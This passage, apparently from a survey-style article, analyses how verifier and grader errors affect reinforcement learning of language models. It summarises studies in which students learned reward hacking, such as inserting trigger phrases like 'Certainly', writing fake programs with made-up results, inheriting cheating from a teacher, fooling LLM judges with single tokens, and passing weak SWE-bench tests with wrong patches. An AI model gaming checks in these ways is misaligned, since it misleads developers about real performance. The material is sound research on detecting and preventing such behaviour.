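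Measuring a low error rate takes a large sample. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a guide to software for evaluating speaker recognition, gives the rule of thumb that a meaningful evaluation needs at least 30 errors of each kind. At a false acceptance rate of 20%, a checker makes about 30 errors in 150 wrong answers, but at 0.1% it takes about 30,000 wrong answers to produce that many. Finding no errors in 300 wrong answers only makes it likely that the rate is below about 1%, and the table above shows how much 1% differs from 0.1%.

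The expert needs to read only the answers the checker passes, not all 30,000 wrong ones, because nearly everything the checker rejects is wrong. If the model solves a set of problems 2% of the time, about 30,600 attempts contain 30,000 wrong answers. The checker in the example would pass about 610 of the 30,600, including 30 wrong ones. It still has to run on every attempt, which rules out slow checks such as laboratory experiments.

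The reference used to judge a checker can also be wrong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had answer keys for their mathematics problems, but still used several other programs and two language models to recheck answers that a program had marked wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding example from Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer test suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were really wrong.

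### Probing for errors that a sample would miss

A random sample shows how a checker handles typical answers. To find its weak points, an auditor has to construct answers on purpose.

An auditor can measure false rejection by rewriting correct answers in equivalent forms and counting how many the checker rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers this way, and they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two set-ups of one software library disagreed on about half of the rewrites. The audit also found that one set-up accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, a false acceptance that a random sample could easily miss.

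To measure false acceptance, the auditor submits wrong answers designed to pass. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Zhao and colleagues gave grading models single symbols and stock opening phrases instead of solutions. Gupta and Joshi report average false acceptance rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Rajan used this kind of test on code in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). The automated attack beat the SWE-bench Verified tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks, and a single attempt succeeded on 18.4%.

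These figures show that an error exists and how easily a determined search finds it, but not how often a student would come across it. Some probes are also more extreme than anything a student would plausibly write. In another experiment in the survey, a search through a grading model's likely outputs found tokens that pushed false acceptance above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and dataset, while more realistic tokens reached at most 58%.

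### Measured error rates

Grading models and test suites mostly err by accepting wrong answers, but there are exceptions to both. Gupta and Joshi cite *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri et al., 2026) on a scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted few wrong answers but rejected many right ones. Rajan found that 61.9% of the test suites language models wrote for bug fixes were defective and rejected the known correct patch.

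Figures come from Gupta and Joshi's survey where the last column also names them. A dash means the source gives no figure. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval is a set of 164 Python exercises.

| Checker | Answers it judged | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | Cai and colleagues, in Gupta and Joshi |
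| Rule-based | Mathematics; general science | – | 7–14%; 42–65% | *From Accuracy to Robustness*, in Gupta and Joshi |
| Rule-based, four set-ups | Equivalent rewrites of right answers | – | 4.8–46.2% | Xin, in Gupta and Joshi |
| Original HumanEval tests | Programs by 17 models | 1.5–31% | – | Iyengar |
| Original MBPP tests | Programs by an untrained student | 15.3%, about half of them really wrong | – | Zhang, in Gupta and Joshi |
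| Language model as grader | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Cai and colleagues, in Gupta and Joshi |
| One of eight language models, at random | MATH-500 | 50.7% | 6.9% | Iyengar |
| Qwen2.5-72B as grader, without a key | Mathematics by Llama-3.1-8B; by Qwen3-32B | 32%; 83% | – | Zhou and colleagues |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Right answers and deliberately corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | El Mansouri and colleagues, in Gupta and Joshi |

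The studies used different problems, models and authorities, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, every measured false acceptance rate for a grading model in the table is far above the 0.1% needed for the 2% problem. Only the rule-based checker on MATH-500 looks strict enough, and 500 problems are too few to confirm a rate that low.

### Error rates move as the generator improves

Zhou and colleagues had fifteen models, from 2B to 72B parameters plus GPT-4o, grade each other's answers without seeing the answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. The comparison was fair because it included only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, with one wrong answer from each. If half of each generator's answers are right and the grader accepts 95% of the right ones,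 then 75% of the answers it accepts from the weaker generator will be right, but only 53% of those from the stronger one.

Weak models make errors that are easy to spot, such as arithmetic slips, self-contradictions and missing final answers. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for such errors in 98,782 wrong answers and found that they became rarer as the models writing the answers got stronger. A strong model tends to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake. The pattern held when the graders reasoned at length before giving a verdict, and when the grader was much larger (Qwen3-235B).

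False rejections are concentrated among hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems were rejected, against 0.6% in the easiest. The grader, GPT-4o, often solved the problem itself and compared results, so it marked right answers wrong when its own solution was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's own solution was wrong in 39.1% of its false rejections on hard problems. A student that overtakes this kind of grader will therefore lose credit for many of the answers that show it has done so.

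A grader with the worst figures on both measures would accept 51% of right answers and 83% of wrong ones. On the problem where 2% of answers are right, only 1.2% of the answers it accepted would be right, so filtering would lower the share of right answers. The two figures come from different graders, and actual results in mathematics were less extreme. On hard problems, the average of the two success rates (right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected) levelled off at about 65%, where 50% is chance. However, graders did fall below 50% on hard logic and science questions with three or four options.

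Fixed test suites also accept a larger share of wrong programs when stronger models write them. The HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across the 17 models Iyengar examined, the ranking by false acceptance almost matched the ranking by ability, with a correlation of 0.97. If a checker gives scores, a developer can correct much of this increase by resetting the pass mark, but a test suite that returns only pass or fail has no mark to reset. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more of the wrong answers from a 70B model than from an 8B one. The difference vanished when Iyengar reset the mark for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed.

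All of these comparisons are between different models, so they are weaker evidence about a single student during training. Where researchers have tracked a checker during training, the results are mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's experiment the leaky MBPP tests did not reward more wrong programs over 800 steps of training. But when a weak model graded medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger grader showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the student's own answers at the start and end of training.

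### Why one average rate is not enough

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error a checker makes. On a problem where 2% of attempts are right, a checker that rejects every attempt is 98% accurate.

Averaging each rate over many problems can also be misleading when the rates vary with difficulty. Suppose that 80 of 100 problems are easy, with half the attempts right and a false acceptance rate of 1%, and that the other 20 are hard, with 2% of attempts right and a false acceptance rate of 30%. The average false acceptance rate is 6.8%. Using that average for the hard problems gives an estimate that 22% of accepted answers are right, when only 6% are.

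Iyengar measured an error of this kind on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With 64 attempts per question, using the majority vote of nine grader verdicts instead of one verdict raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. A forecast from average error rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points, which was too high because the graders' errors varied with the difficulty of the question. A forecast that kept each question's own error rates, measured on 32 labelled attempts per question from a separate set of questions, predicted 4.6 points.

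An average error rate also doesn't show how much a second opinion would help. If eight graders each accepted a random half of the wrong answers, about 15% of wrong answers would be accepted by six or more graders. On MATH-500, a third were. Taking the majority of nine verdicts there slightly raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%, while on GPQA it cut the rate by a quarter.

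## What training on a flawed checker does to a student

An audit before training measures how a checker grades the answers a student writes at that point. Those answers then change during reinforcement learning in response to the checker's verdicts. Random grading errors mostly slow learning, but errors the student can learn to cause may stop or reverse its progress, even if they were rare at the start.

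### Random errors

Suppose the checker errs at random, so that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. As before, p is the share of the student's answers that are right, T is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and F is the false acceptance rate. The student's average reward is

pT + (1 − p)F = F + Jp, where J = T − F.

J also equals one minus the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. With rates of 20% and 10%, J is 0.7, and a student that is right 30% of the time earns 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41 on average. If it improves to 50%, it earns 0.55, so a 20-point gain in accuracy raises its reward by only 0.14.

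The constant F has no effect on the direction of learning, because the training rule compares each attempt with the average of its group. Learning depends instead on J, the gap between the average reward for a right answer (0.9 here) and for a wrong one (0.2). The rule also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, right answers from the 30% student would get an average weight 2.18 higher than wrong ones with an exact checker, but only 1.42 higher with the flawed one. The student still moves in the right direction, but each update favors right answers only about 65% as strongly, so learning is slower. If J is zero, right and wrong answers get the same average reward and the student learns nothing useful. If J is negative, training favors wrong answers.

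The false acceptance rate limits the accuracy that filtering and repeated sampling can reach, but random errors need not limit reinforcement learning. If the checker's mistakes are redrawn on every attempt, a particular wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.2 and a right one gets 0.9, so the student maximizes its reward by always being right. Reinforcement learning is limited when the checker accepts the same wrong answer every time, because that answer then gets as much reward as a right one.

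Gupta and Joshi report that *Rate or Fate?* (Rad et al., 2026) derived this dependence on J and confirmed it in code generation. False acceptances lowered scores more than false rejections did. At J = 0.3, students scored 14.6 when most of the checker's errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 with an error-free checker.

In another study in the survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. A 7B model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct verdicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors when they fixed the length of training and penalised the student for moving away from its starting point. Under such limits, a student that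 learns more slowly can end up worse.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can undo random errors on average. Cai and colleagues' "backward" correction does this by replacing each reward r (0 or 1) with (r − F)/J. At the rates above, an accepted answer earns 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 and a rejected one earns −0.2/0.7 ≈ −0.29. A right answer passes 90% of the time, so it averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1. A wrong answer passes 20% of the time, so it averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 ≈ 0. These averages match the rewards an exact checker would give. However, dividing by a small J magnifies chance errors. At J = 0.1, the rewards for an accepted and a rejected answer differ by 10 instead of 1, and chance errors also grow tenfold.

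Cai and colleagues' "forward" correction needs only the false rejection rate, here 0.1. Each accepted answer gets a weight of 0.1 and each rejected one a weight of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. A right answer then averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, which is −J. Training directly lowers only the probability of wrong answers, but right answers become more likely because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Cai and colleagues use these weights in place of the usual averaging step, which would cancel either correction.

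With a rule-based mathematics checker and its natural errors, the forward correction raised the average scores of four small models on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points. All four scored lower when the reward came from a grading model's verdicts than when it came from the uncorrected rule-based checker, and a 3B Llama model fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7%.

Cai and colleagues also tested checker errors that did not fit their assumptions. The checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Uncorrected training lowered a 1.5B model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. But the false acceptances were determined by a scrambling calculation on the question and answer, so the student had no practical way to predict them.

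### Why the correction fails when the student can cause the error

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also any answer that contains a certain phrase, and that 5% of the student's wrong answers contain it. Before training, F is 5% and J is 0.95, so a developer who assumed random errors would expect almost normal learning. But a wrong answer with the phrase earns the full reward of 1 every time. If the student learns to use the phrase in every answer, all its wrong answers are accepted, so F rises to 100% and J falls to 0.

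Backward correction at the original rates does not help, because an accepted answer still earns (1 − 0.05)/0.95 = 1, whether it is right or merely contains the phrase. Remeasuring the rates during training does not help much either, because once every answer passes, the verdicts no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Gupta and Joshi call a false acceptance exploitable when the student can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They found no test of either correction against such errors. In one experiment they cite, the answer keys contained wrong answers drawn from the model's own mistakes, and the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

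### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to an exact checker and measured the effect on students trained with it. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. Because a program can compute every answer, the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the reward the student received. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, neither of them instruction-tuned, for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four attempts at each question.

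The table gives each student's single-attempt accuracy on 500 new questions after training. A delayed student learns more slowly than it would with an exact checker but eventually reaches a similar level. A student on a plateau improves and then stalls well below that level. A student that collapses gets worse during training.

| Error added to the checker | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
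| None | Normal learning | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | Delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | Delay | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | Delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
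| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. "Delay" is a generous description of OLMo's result, because OLMo ended training at 80.0%, 13.5 points below normal learning.

The students could learn to avoid false rejections that depended on format. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all right answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misclassified, and both then improved at arithmetic. This only works if the student can give the right answer in a form the checker accepts. If the checker rejects every answer in some domain, the student learns nothing from it there.

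On the plateau with near-misses, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all attempts then earned the same reward, so training no longer had differences in reward to learn from. The "Certainly" error left much of Qwen's ability intact. On 90.0% of questions, at least one of the student's 16 attempts was right, compared with 91.0% after training with the exact checker. But the student did not gain the reliability that makes up most of what reinforcement learning usually adds.

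The "python" error did more damage because, along with the word, the student learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up a result. These answers always passed the check, while answers from real arithmetic sometimes failed, so training replaced the arithmetic with fake programs.

To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, the researchers repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases, training one OLMo model for each. They first measured how often the untrained model used each phrase, and whether its answers containing the phrase were better or worse than its other answers to the same question. They call this second measure the phrase's conditional advantage. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

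| Phrase that the checker rewarded | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that tended to come with right answers spread during training and led to a plateau. Common phrases that tended to come with wrong answers caused a collapse, but training removed rare ones before they could spread. "Reason step by" ruined the student, while "let me verify" had almost no effect, although the first phrase was only about twice as common.

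When the checker accepted near-misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the students did worse, especially OLMo. One likely reason is that rewarding near-misses on one side pulls the students' guesses away from the right answer, while rewarding them on both sides keeps the guesses centred on it. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the students stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally.

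Egashira and colleagues then tested how often a perfect checker would need to be used. Using one every 10 steps meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, while preventing collapse took one every 2 steps. At 256 answers per step for 500 steps, these schedules require 12,800 and 64,000 perfect checks. A laboratory that runs ten experiments a day would need about three and a half years to do 12,800. Even with the perfect checks, the students usually kept the habit that triggered the error and learned to combine it with correct work.

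The results held in repeated runs, with other training rules and with a 32B model. Still, the researchers built these errors to be easy to trigger and tested only one arithmetic task. Natural errors can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a student trained against a grading model that overrated stock openings. By the end, 94% of the student's outputs contained little more than one such opening. With another grading model, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed.

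### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Other natural errors seem almost harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5B coding model on 250 short Python exercises under two reward schemes, after publishing the main hypotheses and analysis plan. One scheme rewarded the model for passing the exercises' original tests, about three per exercise. The other rewarded it for passing a separate suite of about 105 generated tests per exercise. Zhang ran each scheme five times for 400 steps and scored every run on 292 unseen exercises, using the larger kind of suite.

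The weak tests overstated progress during training but did not measurably reduce it. They gave 8.37 points more reward, yet the runs trained on them finished only 0.20 points behind on the unseen exercises (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Both sets of runs beat the starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on one group of unseen exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 on the other.

The weak tests did make real mistakes. About half of the programs that passed them but failed the longer suite were actually wrong. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the longer suite stayed at about 15% throughout training, and the untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes and did not teach the model new ones. The random-error theory predicts that wrong answers will disappear when J is positive. They declined slightly in one of the three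 model families Zhang tested and held steady in the other two, as expected when a test suite accepts the same wrong program every time.

The experiment offers only limited reassurance. A gap of 0.74 points would be about a third of the students' total gain, so the weak tests may have reduced that gain by more than the average suggests. The models were also small and the training short. The problem did not grow over 800 steps, but for one of the two model families Zhang trained for that long, the test could easily have missed a modest increase.

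### Errors that work on many questions

In the arithmetic experiment, one habit got wrong answers past the checker on every question. But in Zhang's experiment, a wrong program that passed the tests for one exercise was usually useless for any other, so the student had no general trick to learn.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated the effect of a checker accepting the same wrong answer on many problems, using a tiny model and 64 single-digit multiplications. For each multiplication, the checker accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer, and the experiment varied how many multiplications shared the same wrong answer. At the start, 12.8% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. After training, that share averaged 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted for only one multiplication and 16.0% when the same one was accepted for all 64. True accuracy was 97.4%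 in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

The difference arises because the student uses the same parameters for every question. Training pushes it towards a wrong answer on questions whose check accepts that answer, and away from it on questions whose check rejects it. Li and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a wrong answer becomes more common if the share of questions that accept it is larger than the student's overall pass rate. An answer accepted on 40% of questions would become more common while the student passes 30% of its checks, then less common once it passes 60%. When they gave the student separate parameters for each question, the effect disappeared.

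Wrong answers consistently spread more when the error applied to more questions, but the size of the training steps also mattered. In the ten runs where the wrong answer worked on every question, between 2% and 56% of rewarded answers were wrong by the end of training at the standard step size. With steps three times as large, all ten runs got worse, by 60 percentage points on average. At the two largest step sizes, even wrong answers that worked on only one question spread. Li and colleagues also found that two repairs that removed the same number of errors could leave true accuracy as much as 38 percentage points apart, so a developer should first repair the mistakes that the student repeats across many questions.

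The evidence suggests that Zhang's reassuring result applies when the checker's errors are scattered and specific to single questions. Egashira and colleagues' warning applies when the checker reliably rewards an undeserving behaviour across many questions and the student already produces that behaviour sometimes. Partial test suites can have both kinds of error. A missing test case usually lets a few wrong programs pass on one task, while a weakness in the software that runs the tests may affect every task.

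### Why the training record cannot show which case applies

A student's reward can rise while its true accuracy falls. Suppose 50% of a student's answers pass the check and 30% of those are wrong, so 35% of all its answers are both right and accepted. If 60% later pass but 45% of those are wrong, a developer watching the reward would see a gain of ten points, although the share of answers that are both right and accepted has fallen to 33%.

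Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that monitoring the same data more carefully cannot guarantee a solution to the checker's errors. Two situations can have the same questions, student and checker, yet every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. The student receives the same rewards and trains in the same way in both, so the records look the same. Any method that relies only on these records must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both. It also cannot guarantee fewer wrong answers without the risk of suppressing right ones.

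This is a worst-case result, and reading a student's answers can still be useful. Someone who knows arithmetic can spot a made-up sum, but they are using knowledge that the checker's verdicts do not contain.

Moya and colleagues then tested the effect of auditing a random sample of accepted answers to learn which are actually right. They use the errors they find to work out a change to the student that makes such errors less likely, then remove the part of that change that would affect the overall pass rate. The student still improves on the checker at the same immediate rate, but more of the improvement comes from right answers.

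Researchers trained a 0.5B model to replace digits in a sequence according to rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the checker but only 2.2% were right. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of the student's answers were right, and auditing all of them raised this to 97.2%. The set-up favoured cheating, because the prompts contained a misleading hint and the model had already learned from examples of cheating. The method also assumes that audits are correct and that the checker never rejects a right answer. Even so, the rise from 2.2% to 95.2% is strong evidence that a partial audit can be enough, at least where one kind of cheating dominates.

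### What a student inherits from its teacher

A student that copies a teacher before reinforcement learning can pick up the teacher's ways of fooling a checker along with its skills. Gupta and Joshi report on *Countdown-Code* (2026), in which Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on problem-solving examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Without the copying stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their true performance plateaued instead of collapsing.

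The study covers too few models to establish how often copying leads to cheating, but it shows that a trace of cheating in the data can be enough. The training rule helps explain why. If a student cheats on 1.2% of its attempts, the same share as in its training data, about 9% of its groups of eight attempts will contain at least one cheat. On a problem the student cannot otherwise solve, a single cheat is the only accepted attempt in the group, and the training rule gives it a weight of +2.65. If four of the eight attempts had passed, each would get only +1. Cheating is therefore reinforced most strongly on hard problems, where the student has the most room to gain on its teacher.

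Filtering the teacher's answers with the same checker does not remove the cheats, because successful cheats pass it. Like other false acceptances, cheats also make up a larger share of the accepted answers on harder problems. Khalifa and colleagues removed the inherited cheating by filtering the examples with a check of true performance. A developer who can run a few thousand such checks may therefore benefit from using some of them on the teacher's examples before training starts.

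Copying may also change which errors a student is vulnerable to. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an older model that had already been through instruction training. The "python" error did not affect it because it never wrote the word. But when the checker accepted near-misses, the model got worse at every tolerance they tried except the tightest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already produce nearly right answers, so the rewards did little to improve it. A student that has just copied a good teacher is likely to be in the same position. Students do not always inherit cheating, though. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B resisted it even after training on the contaminated examples, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

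### How far the evidence reaches

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models and mathematical tasks. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a model, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central findings depend on a single training run or a single pairing of student and grading model.

The dependence on Qwen matters because these models sometimes behave in ways that the theory does not predict. In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. J is zero when rewards are random, so the theory predicts no learning. Other researchers found that the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for a Llama model, which suggests that its training data included many of them. There are competing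 explanations for the gains, which largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems. A student's improvement on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that its checker was sound.

Gupta and Joshi also found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. None of the studies they surveyed trained a model on long, multi-step tasks that involve tools, so the evidence on checkers for such tasks comes only from audits.

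## Software with partial test suites

Software is the easiest domain to train on among those with incomplete checks. Many projects already have a test suite, and a machine can run it thousands of times a day. But developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and those tests can miss many errors when a model submits a different change.

Suppose an online shop's product page shows each product's average rating and crashes when a product has no ratings. A developer writes two tests for the function that calculates the average. One checks that it returns "None", Python's value for "nothing here", when given an empty list, and the other checks that it returns 3 when given ratings of 4 and 2. The table shows six patches (changes to the code) that a model might submit.

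| Patch | Tests | What the tests miss |
|---|---|---|
| Returns None for an empty list; the page then shows "No ratings yet" | Pass | Nothing important |
| Returns None whenever anything goes wrong | Pass | An untried input: one damaged rating makes a product's whole average vanish without an error message |
| Deletes blank entries from the list before averaging | Pass | A side effect: the page counts reviews from the same list and now shows too few |
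| Works, but copies forty lines of code from another file | Pass | Readability: the next developer must fix every bug in two places |
| Returns None; the page shows "Average: None" | Pass | The owner's intent: customers see a meaningless label |
| Leaves the function alone; the page skips it for unrated products | Fail | The page works as the owner asked |

Reinforcement learning on these two tests gives all five passing patches the same reward, so it doesn't train the student to favor the one that works properly. A student can learn to exploit the tests by hiding every error, because this would also pass tests on many other tasks. The patch that skips the function gets no reward, although it solves the owner's problem.

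### Wrong patches that pass

Much of the evidence from real projects comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. Each task pairs a bug report with the tests that accompanied the developers' fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that existing functions still work. The model is given the report and the old code but not the tests, and it solves a task only if every test passes.

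Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three coding tools that had passed SWE-bench. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed for their fix. When the researchers ran every test file in each project, 7.8% of the passing patches failed because they had broken something else.

To find errors that the existing tests miss, the researchers then had a language model write new tests that either the tool's patch or the developers' own patch would pass and the other would fail. The model found such a test for 29.6% of the patches that had passed the existing tests. A difference is not always an error, because a bug report leaves many details open. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 right, but could not settle the other 51. They estimate that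 about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by about six points. This estimate counts only the certain cases, so the true share could be much higher.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else. In one case, a mathematics library wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when users switched off a certain setting. The patch stopped the false error by skipping the check whenever the setting was off, so the library then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

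In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to add tests that would catch more wrong patches. The model wrote tests for code around each fix that the existing tests never ran. It also wrote deliberately wrong patches, kept those that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The strengthened suites rejected 19.8% of the patches from 30 leading coding systems that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). One task required sending a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if the password were a number.

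The strengthened tests lowered the top system's score from 78.8% to 62.2% and moved it from first place to fifth. The runner-up went from 1.4 points behind it to 3.2 points ahead. A student's lead of a point or two over its teacher on partial test suites like the original is therefore weak evidence that the student writes more correct code.

New tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected theirs by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before reporting the main results. If they left those tasks out, the suites would still reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

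The top system's scores also give a rough false acceptance rate. If the strengthened tests are right about every patch that passed the original tests, and every patch that failed the original tests was wrong, then 16.6% of tasks had a wrong patch that passed the original tests and 21.2% had one that failed them. The original tests therefore accepted about 44% of the system's wrong patches. On a problem where only 2% of attempts are right, a checker with that false acceptance rate would accept about 22 wrong patches for every right one. A single system's submissions can't establish the rate for hard problems, but the figure suggests that the original tests give little protection there.

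### What maintainers would accept

Even a perfect test suite would check only what a program does. In open-source projects, developers called maintainers also decide whether to merge a patch (add it to the project's code). In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported how often maintainers would merge patches that pass the tests.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks; 265 of the patches had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and did not tell the reviewers where any patch came from. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes.

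Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treats the shortfall as noise in the reviewers' decisions and divides each model's score by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on maintainers' decisions averaged 24.2 points lower than scores based on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

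This gap is too large for missing test cases alone to explain. The maintainers could reject a patch for not solving the problem, for breaking other code, or for poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for failing to solve the problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the main change was that patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models. Better test results therefore did not always come with similar gains in the qualities that tests leave out.

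METR also found that scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls this weak evidence, and it is too weak to show that the gap is widening.

METR notes that its study covers part of one benchmark and one way of running the models. The bugs were old, and the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks. They may have recognised some human patches, which would raise the 68% baseline and exaggerate the gap. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The models had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were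 incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it suspects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so later ones may do better.

The 68% baseline means that maintainers turned down about a third of the patches their own projects had once accepted, although they rated the average human patch 90% of the way to being mergeable. Maintainers can judge many things that tests cannot, but a student trained on their verdicts would often lose reward over matters of taste.

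### Right patches that fail

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions, but many flaws remained. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of these tasks so flawed that even a very capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

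On 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required patches to match details of the developers' own solution. One task, based on a bug report, was to make a tool show the types of variables in its diagrams. The developers' fix added a function called "get_annotation", which the tests load by name but the report never mentions, so a working patch fails if it names the function something else. On a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. In one case, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, but the task described only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

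METR found far fewer false rejections. Its maintainers reviewed the 31 AI patches that had failed the tests and found valid patches on only one of the 27 tasks involved (3.7%).

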